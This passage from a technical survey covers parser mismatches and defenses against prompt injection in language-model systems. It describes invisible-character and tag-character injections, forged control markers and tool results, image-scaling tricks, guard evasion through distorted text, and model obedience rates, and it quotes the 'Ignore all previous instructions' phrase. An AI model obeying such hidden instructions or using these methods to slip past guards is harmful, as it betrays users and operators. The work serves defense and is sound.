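Servers can also interpret other parts of a request differently. In another of the paper's examples, a proxy that stores copies of public files reads an address as pointing to an image, while the final server reads it as a request for the user's account page. The proxy then stores the private page where anyone can fetch it. HTTP/2, the next version of the protocol, prevents the basic form of request smuggling but not this attack, and nearly every server still supports version 1. *WAFFLED* (2025) uses such parsing differences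 to get past web application firewalls, which are filters placed in front of websites.

Most research on these attacks has searched for new disagreements between servers, often with programs that send the same unusual request to many servers and compare the results. Companies then patch the server or add a firewall rule. Topcuoglu and colleagues propose a defense that doesn't depend on knowing each disagreement. Every server attaches to the request a record of how it read the address, the host name and the length of the body. The next server compares this record with its own reading and closes the connection if they differ. They built versions for Apache, NGINX, HAProxy, Varnish and Cloudflare, and the defense stopped the attacks in three case studies based on real incidents. A digital signature would not stop many of these attacks, because nobody alters the message on the way.

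This design also avoids a delay that rewriting causes. A proxy that puts a whole request into canonical form has to wait for all of it to arrive, which roughly doubles the transfer time at that proxy. Servers that only compare their readings of the request can forward data as it comes in.

HTML sanitizers have a similar problem. They remove scripts from text that users post on a website, such as comments. A typical one parses the text into a tree of page elements, deletes everything that is not on an approved list, and writes the tree out as text again. The visitor's browser then parses this text for a second time. Write s for the function that turns a tree into text and p for the browser's parser. The sanitizer is reliable only if

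p(s(t)) = t

for every tree t that it produces. But the HTML standard warns that writing out a tree and parsing the result may give a different tree.

The standard even requires two readings of one element, "noscript", which contains material for browsers that do not run scripts. A parser with scripts switched off reads its contents as ordinary markup, while a parser with scripts switched on treats them as plain text until it reaches the closing tag. Suppose the characters of that closing tag appear inside an image description. With scripts off, they are part of the description, but with scripts on, they end the element and the browser treats what follows as part of the page. Building the sanitizer from the browser's own parser doesn't solve this, because sanitizers usually run that parser with scripts off for safety. A sanitizer can delete the element, as a normalizer would, or insert the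 cleaned tree directly into the page so that nothing has to parse it again.

### What the guard and the main model receive

The tokenizer is the most important parser in a language-model system. For example, a guard whose tokenizer drops capital letters may classify a different text from the one the main model receives.

Even two copies of the same model can receive different tokens for the same text. A tokenizer's configuration may specify Unicode normalization, but the inference engine, the program that runs the model, has to carry it out. Unicode can represent "é" as a single code point or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and a common normalization form called NFC turns the second version into the first. If one engine applies NFC and another skips it, they will give the model different tokens for the two-part "é". An engine can lose this step without any error message, as happened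 with the Brazilian model Manacá-1B during a file conversion. To check whether an engine normalizes text, a builder can read its documentation or source code, or tokenize both versions of "é" and compare the results. This is harder with models offered over the Internet, since some companies do not publish their tokenizers.

Unusual tokens would matter less if they merely confused the main model, but models are surprisingly good at reading distorted text. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on school mathematics problems in which every character was a separate token, a format the models would rarely have seen in training.

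| Model | Correct with normal tokens | Correct with one token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Within each family, the larger models' scores fell less. This is a problem for builders because guard models tend to be small. The tests measured mathematics, not attack detection, but they suggest that a small guard model could fail to process a text that a large main model still handles correctly.

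Zhuo and colleagues tried to stop people from cheating in online exams by putting invisible characters after every visible one. The problems looked normal on the screen but were meant to confuse a model if someone copied them into it. DeepSeek-Reasoner's score on the mathematics problems fell from 94.4 percent to 88.5 percent with one invisible character after each visible one, and to 70.6 percent with three. Qwen3-30B's score fell from 95.6 percent to 57.5 percent with one and 2.2 percent with three. A builder therefore has to test a particular model to find out whether it can read distorted text.

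The models' answers partly show how they handled the invisible characters. With one invisible character each time and its extended reasoning switched off, Qwen3-30B wrote out a cleaned version of the problem in 67 percent of its answers before trying to solve it, though this version often contained mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B did this in about 5 percent. Qwen3-30B was repairing the message after any input filter would have checked it, much like the web server that removed the semicolon.

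Schwarz notes that people can often get past filters and learned classifiers by changing how they express a request. In Schwarz's tests of commercial models, the setups that were better at interpreting a disguised request were sometimes also more likely to act on it if no safeguard intervened at that stage. There were exceptions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, improving the main model's ability to interpret disguised requests does not automatically make a system safer, because the guard must be able to interpret them too.

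### Checking two versions

A dual-view check runs the guard G on both the original text x and its canonical form c(x). The system blocks the message if either G(x) or G(c(x)) raises an alarm.

A guard can detect some things only in the original text and others only in the canonical form. For example, if a sanitizer removes hyphens and the guard looks for "phf", the original "p-h-f" does not match, but the canonical form does. Hundreds of invisible characters make a text suspicious, but the guard can see them only in the original because the sanitizer removes them.

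Checking both the original text and its canonical form is bifurcating analysis with two branches, and it has the same limits. If a sanitizer has k optional rewrites, the guard must check 2^k versions to cover every combination. Ten rewrites give 1,024 versions, so a builder has to choose a few to check. More versions also mean more false alarms. If the guard wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless originals and 1 percent of their canonical forms, the combined rate is between 1 and 2 percent, depending on how often it flags both versions of the same message.

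It also matters which version the system forwards to the main model. If it forwards c(x), the guard has checked exactly what the model receives, at least up to the tokenizer. If it forwards x, both checks rely on guesses about how the model will read the message, and the model may interpret it in a way the guard never checked. Schwarz recommends treating any decoded or transformed content as untrusted until it has been classified again. If a model first writes out a cleaned version of a distorted text, that version would also need to be checked before the system acts on the answer.

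### Testing for agreement

Builders can look for disagreements between the filter and the model before an attacker does. Network researchers built tools for this kind of testing. *A Tool for Offline and Live Testing of Evasion Resilience* (Juan, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) describes one called idsprobe, which takes a recording of network traffic and produces many variants, each with a different kind of ambiguity, so that a tester can see which ones a monitor misreads.

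A tokenizer parity test applies the same idea to text. If two engines run the same model, the test is simple, because they should produce the same tokens for every input. A guard and a main model with different vocabularies will produce different tokens even when everything works. For these, a tester can turn the tokens back into text and compare the results. Let E be the function that turns text into tokens and D the function that turns tokens back into text, with subscripts for the guard and the main model. The test checks whether

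D_guard(E_guard(x)) = D_main(E_main(x)).

If the guard's tokenizer converts everything to lowercase, the test will fail on the first capital letter. Some differences will be harmless, such as a space that one decoder adds before a comma, so a person has to review the differences. The test also doesn't check whether the two models interpret the text the same way.

How much a passed test shows depends on which inputs were tested. Aubard and colleagues argue that programs that generate random or evolving inputs are good at finding new examples but bad at covering every case. They could cover every case because two pieces of data can overlap in only nine ways. For text, a tester can check every code point on its own, since UTF-8 can encode only 1,112,064 of them, but there are more than a trillion pairs. Even testing every pair may not be enough. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* found that,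 for network monitors, agreement on short cases does not guarantee agreement on longer ones.

A tester therefore has to pick combinations that are likely to cause trouble, such as accents after unusual letters, invalid bytes next to valid ones, and text that resembles a control marker. The tester also has to repeat the tests after every update to the guard, the main model or either engine, because the results can go out of date, as Snort's policies did.

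### Sharing a parser, rejecting or rewriting

A shared parser is the best choice when one team controls both the guard and the executor. The two can't parse a tool request differently if a program parses it once and passes the result to both, as in Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's work. If several organizations run the programs, the programs can instead compare how each one parsed the request, as in Topcuoglu and colleagues' design. The drawback is that everyone has to adopt the same software or the same extra headers.

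A builder can get part of this benefit for ordinary text by choosing a guard that uses the same tokenizer as the main model. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, comes from the same family as Meta's Llama models. But the guard and the main model may still interpret the same tokens differently, as the small and large Qwen3 models did in Zhuo and colleagues' experiment.

A strict grammar removes ambiguity by rejecting any message that could be read in two ways. It suits messages written by programs, because a correct program can always follow the rules, and a program whose message is rejected can report an error. A web server could refuse every request that gives its length in two ways, and few honest users would notice. The same policy would regularly reject legitimate text written by people. An "é" stored as a letter plus a separate accent is legal Unicode, and older Apple computers stored accented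 file names that way, so a filter that rejected it would turn away people who had done nothing unusual.

Rewriting is most useful where the builder can change neither the sender nor the recipient, as with email from strangers on its way to a model that another company runs. It avoids rejecting messages from harmless senders and doesn't require a profile of every possible recipient. But it works only if the canonical form keeps what the user needs, and some text, like TCP's urgent pointer, can't be rewritten without risking that loss. For example, a user who pastes an encoded string may want the model to decode it or to explain why it is broken, and a sanitizer that decodes it in advance can remove the evidence needed for the explanation. A safe rewrite has to come before the guard's check, and the main model should receive exactly the text that passed.

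## Removing text that the model reads and people cannot see

Unicode includes hundreds of characters that have no visible shape. Most have a legitimate purpose, such as controlling whether neighboring letters join, but an attacker can also use them to hide text in a document from people while a model still receives it. A sanitizer can handle these characters, and related tricks such as look-alike letters, by converting text to a canonical form. The Unicode standard leaves several choices about this conversion to the sanitizer's builder, and some of those choices damage ordinary text.

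### Cleaning characters in four steps

The first step is to decode the bytes into valid Unicode. Deleting invalid bytes is the worst way to handle them. For example, a filter that searches for "phf" finds no match if an invalid byte follows the "p", but the forbidden string appears if a later program deletes that byte. Sivonen (2018), in *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements*, pointed out that deletion is more dangerous than reporting an error or inserting the replacement character, a visible symbol that keeps the letters apart. The Unicode Consortium recommends a procedure that inserts at least one replacement character for each invalid sequence and never consumes the valid characters beside it.

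The second step is to apply a normalization form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four, and a sanitizer will usually need one of two:

- NFC merges different ways of writing the same character, such as the two ways of storing "é".
- NFKC does the same and also replaces stylistic variants, such as circled letters and superscripts, with plain characters.

NFC and NFKC are both canonicalizations. Texts that are equivalent under NFC should always look the same, but NFKC also equates texts that may look different and sometimes mean different things.

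| Original text | After NFC | After NFKC | After removing invisible characters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "é" stored as "e" plus an accent | "é" as one code point | "é" as one code point | Unchanged |
| 2⁵ | Unchanged | 25 | Unchanged |
| 1¼ | Unchanged | 11⁄4 | Unchanged |
| "ﬁle", with "fi" as one character | Unchanged | "file" | Unchanged |
| "phf" with a zero-width space inside | Unchanged | Unchanged | "phf" |
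| "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а" | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

NFKC can change the value of a number, turning 2⁵ into 25 and 1¼ into 11⁄4. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text, and compares it to converting everything to uppercase. NFC is therefore safer for text the model reads. NFKC is still useful for a second copy used only for filtering, because it lets a keyword search find a word written in circled letters.

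With either form, joining pieces of a document that were normalized separately can produce text that is not normalized. If one piece ends in "e" and the next begins with a separate accent, each piece is already in NFC but the joined text is not. The sanitizer has to normalize again after joining the pieces.

The third step deals with invisible and direction-changing characters, which neither form removes. Direction controls help programs display Arabic or Hebrew correctly next to English, but they can also mislead a reader. If someone puts a right-to-left override before the letters "fhp", a person sees "phf" while the model still receives "fhp". If the sanitizer removes the override and shows the cleaned text to the person too, both get "fhp".

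The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) permits simple marks that indicate text direction in the name displayed beside an email address, but forbids controls that keep affecting the text until another character ends them. A sanitizer could reasonably apply the same rule to other short fields, such as file names and titles.

The last step is to handle look-alike letters. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* provides a table that maps characters that look alike to the same representative character. Applying the table to a string gives its "skeleton", and two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. For example, "paypal" spelled with a Cyrillic "а" has the same skeleton as "paypal" in Latin letters.

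A sanitizer should compare skeletons but forward the original text to the model, because making a skeleton can change ordinary text. The table maps the digit 1 to a lowercase "l", so "A1" becomes "Al". It also turns the Russian word "оса" (wasp) into the Latin letters "oca".

Checking for look-alikes works best on names that have to match something, such as a web domain or a tool. In running text it would raise too many false alarms, because many ordinary Latin and Cyrillic words have a possible look-alike in the other script. A word that mixes the two scripts is more suspicious, but an attacker can avoid mixing them by spelling a word such as "scope" entirely in Cyrillic letters. The table of look-alikes is also still growing. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode 18.0.0* notes describe additions and corrections from a large backlog of public suggestions.

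Builders should check which of the Unicode Consortium's reports on this subject they are following. An older one, *Unicode Security Considerations*, has not been maintained since 2014, and the Consortium warns that its recommendations may now be misleading.

### Which invisible characters to remove

Unicode assigns every code point to one general category, and one of these is called "format". Deleting every format character would not remove all invisible text, because the category leaves out the invisible fillers used in Korean and variation selectors, which are invisible characters that set which version of the preceding character is displayed. It would also delete some visible characters, such as the Arabic number sign.

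A better starting point is the Unicode property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, which marks characters that a program should display as nothing if it does not support them. The property covers all variation selectors, the Korean fillers and almost all format characters, though not the visible ones. It also covers ranges of code points reserved for future invisible characters, so a rule that follows the property will apply to those characters too.

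"Ignorable" describes only how a program should display a character it doesn't support. Many of these characters affect how the text around them looks, and some affect what it means. Deleting all of them would have these effects:

| Character | Where people use it | What happens if a sanitizer deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width non-joiner | Persian | A word meaning "a letter" becomes one meaning "names of" |
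| Zero-width non-joiner | Malayalam | The word for "eyewitness" is written incorrectly |
| Zero-width joiner | Sinhala | The "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" takes an unacceptable form |
| Zero-width joiner | Emoji | An astronaut becomes a person and a rocket |
| Tag characters | The flags of Scotland and Wales | Both become a plain black flag |
| Variation selectors | Emoji, mathematical symbols and Chinese characters | The reader may see a different version of the character |
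| Soft hyphen | Long words | The word loses a suggested place for a line break |

The Persian, Malayalam and Sinhala examples come from *Unicode Security Mechanisms*. The Persian one is the most serious because the result is still a correct word, so neither the user nor the model would have any sign that the sanitizer had changed it.

A more careful rule depends on where each character occurs. For names and other identifiers, the Unicode Consortium allows a non-joiner only in certain positions, such as between two letters that would otherwise connect. Latin letters don't connect, so the rule allows the non-joiner in the Persian word but not one inside an English word. Joiners are rare enough that the extra check should not slow a program noticeably.

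In March 2026, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed similar tests for other ignorable characters. They would classify a character as misplaced in cases such as these:

- a tag character is not part of a valid emoji;
- a variation selector does not follow a character that it could modify;
- the same ignorable character occurs twice in a row, with an exception for tags;
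- a Korean filler is not next to Korean text.

Freytag and colleagues propose that programs display a misplaced character as a missing glyph, the symbol shown when a font lacks a character. They mention prompt injection as one reason. They were also responding to other organizations' plans to store metadata in variation selectors, a practice relevant to marking a text's origin. The draft release page for the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026) lists new definitions and requirements for variation selectors.

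Such tests preserve Persian words and the Scottish flag but catch a long message written in tag characters. An attacker can still hide a little information by choosing whether to include a joiner where the rules permit one.

### Whether models follow invisible instructions

A model can receive invisible characters without being able to interpret them. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested this with 30 trivia questions, each containing an invisible instruction to give a particular wrong answer. The instructions used either tag characters or zero-width characters. Graves counted a model as following the instruction if it gave the hidden answer and not the correct one.

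The tests also varied how much help the models had. In some, the system prompt contained no hint. In others, it listed the code points and mentioned a hidden instruction, or fully explained how to decode the instruction. Graves ran every condition with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 answers from five models.

| Model | Followed the hidden instruction without the tool | Followed it with the tool |
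|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

These figures average over all the hints, and the hints made a large difference. With neither a hint nor the tool, no model followed more than 1.1 percent of the instructions. With the tool but no hint, the models followed between 0 and 11 percent. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction written in tag characters, and GPT-5.2 followed about 70 percent of those written in zero-width characters.

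Code execution helps because the model can write a short program to decode the characters instead of working out the message from unfamiliar tokens. A model's ability to read hidden text therefore depends on the tools it has. A guard model with no tools might see only odd characters in a document that an agent with code execution could decode.

The models also differed in which characters they could read. GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions written in tag characters, while Claude Opus 4 followed them more often than instructions written in zero-width characters. Graves suspects that differences between tokenizers or training data are responsible, but did not test this. An attacker could include both kinds of characters in one document, so a sanitizer has to handle both.

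The results without hints are the most relevant to a typical attack through a web page, since the page's author cannot edit the system prompt. Graves treats the other results mainly as a measure of what models can do when someone explains the code. Those results would matter more if an attacker could write part of the prompt, for example through a tool's description.

Adding "Ignore all previous instructions" to the hidden text made Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 less likely to obey it, perhaps because their developers had trained them to resist that phrase. The same addition raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed from 43.7 to 59.6 percent. Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones in this test, so a builder should test the current model with the tools it will have.

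### Stripping, escaping or rejecting

A sanitizer that finds a suspicious character can delete it, replace it with something visible, or refuse the whole message. Graves recommends removing tag characters and suspicious zero-width sequences before they reach the model, but warns against deleting every zero-width character because Indic scripts and emoji use some of them.

Deleting invisible characters cleans the text but also destroys evidence. Suppose a user asks why a program treats two identical-looking file names as different, and one of them contains a zero-width space. If the sanitizer deletes that space, the model receives two identical names and cannot find the cause. Deletion can also hide an attack from the people who run the system, unless the sanitizer records what it removed.

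Escaping replaces an invisible character with a visible label, such as its code point. The Unicode Consortium describes a similar "Show Hidden" mode, which can reveal misplaced characters. Visible labels would help the user with the two file names. But labeling every joiner would make a Persian document unreadable, so a sanitizer should label only the misplaced ones.

A language model could still decode an escaped message, because a list of code points contains the same information as the original characters. In the Reverse CAPTCHA tests, Claude Opus 4 followed every tag-character instruction when it had the tool and a system prompt that only identified the code points and mentioned a hidden instruction. It would be safer to show the person the detailed labels and give the model only a short notice, such as "200 invisible characters removed".

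Rejecting text that contains invisible characters works well for tool names and file paths but poorly for emails and pasted articles, because the person who pasted the text may not know the characters are there and may have no easy way to remove them.

### Counting characters per token

Another approach leaves the text alone and looks for signs that someone has disguised it. A tokenizer gives common strings their own tokens, so ordinary words need few tokens and scrambled text needs many. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, use this to detect encoded prompts. Their filter computes

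average characters per token = number of characters ÷ number of tokens

and flags any text whose average falls below a threshold.

For example, GPT-4o's tokenizer turns a 613-character passage from a speech by Martin Luther King into 128 tokens, an average of 4.8 characters each. Shifting every letter three places along the alphabet keeps the passage the same length but raises the count to 294 tokens, so the average falls to 2.1. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter flags only the shifted version.

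Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts and disguised each one in five ways, for example by reversing it or replacing letters with similar-looking numbers. Across four tokenizers, the filter was between 99.1 and 99.8 percent accurate at separating the originals from each type of disguise. GPT-4o's tokenizer gave the same accuracy, 99.6 percent, for four very different disguises. This suggests that most errors were ordinary prompts that the filter flagged by mistake. If so, it flagged a little under 1 percent of the ordinary prompts.

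The filter adds almost no computation, because the system has to tokenize the text anyway, and it can detect an encoding that nobody has described before. It can also slide a five-token window along a document to find a disguised passage within normal text. But it cannot determine why text looks unusual. A DNA sequence or an encoded file that a user wants help with could also fall below the threshold, so it is better to use an alarm to trigger further checks than to block the message.

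Ordinary Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token, so the filter cannot reliably distinguish it from disguised English. Zychlinski and Kainan add a first step that uses GPT-2's older tokenizer to recognize ordinary text in these languages. They did not test disguised Chinese or Arabic, so the method's value for people who write in those languages is unclear.

They didn't test invisible characters either. A long invisible message would probably lower the average number of characters per token, since many tokenizers need at least one token for each unusual character, but one look-alike letter in a long document would hardly change it. Counting characters per token can therefore supplement character cleaning but not replace it.

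### Hidden text on web pages

Text can be hidden in many parts of a web page besides its characters. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) tested the effect of cleaning pages for a retrieval system, which searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the model's prompt. They created 6,200 social-media-style pages with instructions in five places: hidden page elements, text positioned off the screen, image descriptions, labels for accessibility software, and zero-width characters.

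The paper tested three defenses. The first, an HTML sanitizer, removed hidden elements and risky attributes. The second applied NFKC normalization and stripped control characters. The third required the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence and to rewrite any sentence without a citation. The table gives the share of questions for which the model followed a planted instruction.

| Where the instruction was | No defense | HTML cleaning | Unicode cleaning | All three defenses |
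|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Accessibility labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

HTML cleaning did almost nothing against zero-width characters, and Unicode cleaning did almost nothing against hidden page elements. Neither had much effect on accessibility labels. One would expect these results from examining a message field by field, where each ambiguity needs its own fix. Unicode cleaning must have worked against zero-width characters by stripping them, because NFKC leaves them in place.

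The last column includes the citation requirement, so it does not show how well the two kinds of cleaning work without that requirement. Guo and Wei found that in 49 percent of the attacks that still succeeded, the instruction was in the visible text of the page, where neither kind of cleaning would remove it. Another 31 percent used invisible or look-alike characters inside blocks of code. In the remaining 20 percent, the user's question resembled the task the attacker had planted.

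Attackers can also adapt to defenses. Guo and Wei compared fixed instructions with instructions they had adapted to get past the system, using 2,350 pages from real blogs, documentation and forums. Adapting the instructions raised the success rate from 22.7 to 28.9 percent with no defense, and from 4.3 to 5.4 percent with all three defenses. The tests used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best current systems, so the differences between defenses are more informative than the exact rates.

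Cleaning harmless pages made search slightly worse and responses slightly slower. Guo and Wei measured search quality by the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1/r over all searches, where r is the position of the first relevant result. This average fell from 0.462 to 0.450 with both kinds of cleaning. The share of questions that the system could answer fell by about 2 percentage points. HTML cleaning added 3.1 percent to the response time, and Unicode cleaning added less than 0.5 percent.

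Guo and Wei warn that cleaning may also lower recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds, but they report no figure. The loss could be larger for a collection that depends on image descriptions. If a page presents its main result in a chart, the chart's description may be the only text that mentions the result, and a search may miss the page if a sanitizer removes that description.

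### Showing people what the model receives

To remove hidden text, a sanitizer must recognize every place where someone could hide it. A builder can avoid part of this problem by showing the user exactly what the model will receive. If a recruiter's screen displays the text extracted from a CV beside the original page, the recruiter can see a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The program could highlight words that appear only in the extracted text, so the recruiter doesn't have to compare the two versions.

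The preview has to show the final text, after all cleaning and conversion. It also has to show invisible characters, which an ordinary text window would hide. A "Show Hidden" mode would do this by displaying a label or a missing-glyph symbol wherever a character is misplaced.

The same idea applies to images that a service shrinks before the model receives them. If the service reduces an image from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000, each pixel in the smaller image replaces a block of 16 in the original. The simplest method, nearest-neighbor scaling, copies one pixel from each block and discards the other 15. An attacker who knows which pixel it copies can control the whole smaller image by changing a sixteenth of the original's pixels, and a person looking at the original may see only faint noise.

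The choice of scaling method affects how easy this is. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white, and that a block has 15 light pixels with a brightness of 200 and one black pixel. If nearest-neighbor scaling copies the black pixel, the result is 0. Averaging the whole block gives

(15 × 200 + 0) ÷ 16 = 187.5,

which is still light. Averaging therefore makes the smaller copy look much more like the original. Other common methods combine some of the pixels in a block but may ignore the rest, depending on the software.

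A service can avoid the mismatch by refusing images that are too large instead of shrinking them. If it does shrink them, it should show the user the smaller copy. It should also search that copy for written instructions, because a search of the original would miss words that appear only after resizing.

A preview is less useful for an agent that reads hundreds of pages while nobody is watching. A builder can instead limit the model to what a person would see, for example by giving it an image of the displayed page rather than the page's source. The agent then loses image descriptions and other useful hidden text, and it still receives any instructions that an attacker wrote in visible text.

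## Stopping data from imitating control markers

The same characters can reach a model as different tokens, so even a preview of the exact text it receives can hide a difference. Control markers, the reserved tokens that mark where each message begins and ends, have published spellings. If a stranger types one into a document, the tokenizer may turn it into the real marker, and the model may then treat the rest of the document as a new message from the user or the system's operator.

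### Commands and data in one stream

This is an old problem known as in-band signalling, in which commands travel through the same channel as data. On early payphones, a 2600 Hz tone on the voice line signalled to the exchange that the caller had hung up. A toy whistle from boxes of Cap'n Crunch cereal produced the same tone, and people used it to make free calls. Telephone companies eventually sent commands and voices over separate channels. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes prompt injection and SQL injection as cases of the same problem.

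*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the fix for SQL injection works because SQL's grammar lets a parser distinguish code from data. In a prompt, only the control markers have anything like a grammar. A developer can therefore hope to secure the markers completely, but not the ordinary language between them.

### How a typed marker becomes a real one

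A program that uses a chat model stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (such as "user") and content. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a template converts this list into a single sequence of tokens, usually with control markers between the messages. Even models built from the same base model can use different formats. Each marker has a reserved identifier, which is a number set aside for it.

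Many programs write out the whole conversation as text, including the markers, before converting it to tokens. The tokenizer then cannot distinguish a marker written by the template from one in untrusted input. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, in which token 32001 opens the assistant's turn. By default, the tokenizer produces this token wherever it finds the marker's spelling. With a protective setting called split_special_tokens, it converts the same characters into six ordinary tokens, so the model receives the marker's spelling as plain text.

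Mistral's *Control Tokens* lists security against prompt injection as one reason to use control markers. The markers can provide that security only if untrusted parties cannot produce them.

### Most tokenizers remain open with the usual setting

Yang and colleagues audited 256 tokenizers from the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub, and all of them turned typed control markers into real ones. Of these, 99.6 percent also did so through the library's own function for applying a template, which Willison had suggested should prevent this.

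The protective setting is available on all 256 models, but 56.6 percent still produced a real marker with it switched on. This happens because the setting ignores markers that aren't labeled "special", and 56.2 percent of the models had at least one such marker.

| Developer | Tokenizers | Still forgeable with the setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
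| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta, Google and OpenAI | 16 | 0% |
| Others | 132 | 50.8% |

The setting most often misses the markers around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. This is a serious gap for agents, because most of the text they receive from strangers comes through tool results.

### A tokenizer that cannot produce a marker

Yang and colleagues propose "nameless" tokenization, in which each control marker keeps its reserved identifier but no longer has a spelling. It works in three steps:

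1. Copy the tokenizer and empty the table that matches the spellings of markers. The copy still handles ordinary text as before.
2. Apply the chat template with a placeholder where each message will go, so that every marker in the result must have come from the template.
3. Write the reserved identifiers for those markers directly, and use the copy to encode everything else.

Let C be the set of reserved identifiers and E(t) the set of tokens that the copied tokenizer produces from a text t. The guarantee is that

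E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t,

meaning that the two sets never share a member. It holds because the emptied table was the only route from a spelling to a reserved identifier. Nobody has to list possible attacks in advance, including Unicode variants of the markers. The guarantee doesn't cover a service that lets callers submit token numbers instead of text.

A builder has to check that the matching table is the only way text can become a control marker. Zhan and colleagues developed a similar encoder and found an exception in Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, where the identifiers of five tool markers are part of the ordinary vocabulary. For such models, their encoder forbids those five tokens and finds the shortest remaining way to spell the text. Such a spelling always exists because the vocabulary includes a token for every byte. Zhan and colleagues also warn against skipping the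 matching table by calling the tokenizer's inner program directly. That works on the marker spellings a tester would try, but it drops leading spaces and returns nothing for emoji.

### What editing the text destroys

The more common defenses edit the message by stripping markers, masking them with a placeholder, or escaping them with similar-looking characters.

Chen, Piet and colleagues strip markers from the data, repeating the filter until nothing changes, because a single pass can create the string it is supposed to remove. For example, deleting "phf" from "pphfhf" leaves "phf". Repeating the filter gives it one property of a canonicalization, that applying it again has no effect. But the filter also treats a text with markers as equivalent to the same text without them, and the difference matters to a programmer investigating why a prompt log looks wrong.

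Yang and colleagues measured this drawback with 200 questions about blocks of text that contained the model's own markers. The model had to copy a block exactly, name the first marker, count the markers, or replace each one with "REDACTED". The table shows average accuracy across five models.

| Defense | Copy | Name the first | Count | Replace | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
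| Strip | 0% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Mask | 0% | 9.2% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| Escape | 0% | 9.2% | 39.6% | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Nameless | 74.0% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 41.6% | 59.9% |

Without a defense, models did badly because a model copying a marker's text may produce the real marker and end its own answer. Masking and escaping helped only with tasks that don't depend on the marker's exact spelling. Nameless tokenization was the only method that let models copy the text, because it passed every character to them unchanged.

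Network engineers usually had to rewrite packets because they could not change how every machine at a site interpreted them. Someone who runs an open-weight model controls the tokenizer and can remove the ambiguity there, without changing the message or losing any information.

None of these methods changes text without markers. Zhan and colleagues found that their encoder changed no tokens in 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents against injected instructions. Most users would therefore notice no difference between the methods. Yang and colleagues designed their questions to reveal damage and did not measure how often people ask about markers.

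### Text that only looks like a marker

The guarantee covers tokens, but a model may still obey text that merely looks like a marker. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to texts that the five models were supposed to classify or answer questions about. The instruction was always to reply with a particular code and nothing else, but the text before it varied. The system message described the task and did not warn about injections. The table shows how often the code appeared in the answer.

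| Before the instruction | No defense | Strip | Mask | Escape | Nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 74.6% | 77.8% | 94.7% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 59.7% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 64.4% | 23.8% | 7.4% |

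Nameless tokenization lowered the success rate of a forged user turn only from 99.9 to 92.8 percent. The reserved identifier therefore added about 7 percentage points to the attack's success rate, while the marker's appearance added about 30. Misspelled markers worked as well as correctly spelled ones that lacked their identifiers. Stripping lowered the success rate further, to 74.6 percent, presumably because it also removes the marker's appearance.

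Under every defense, forged system turns became more successful on some models. Without the identifier, a forged turn stays inside the user's message as ordinary text, where these models were more likely to obey it. With nameless tokenization, the success rate of forged turns rose from 25.7 to 90.9 percent on Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 100 to 71.3 percent on Qwen3.8-27B.

The fix helped most against forged tool results, which only two of the models' templates allow. Nearly all of that improvement came from Qwen3.8-27B, where the attack success rate fell from 66.2 to 14.5 percent.

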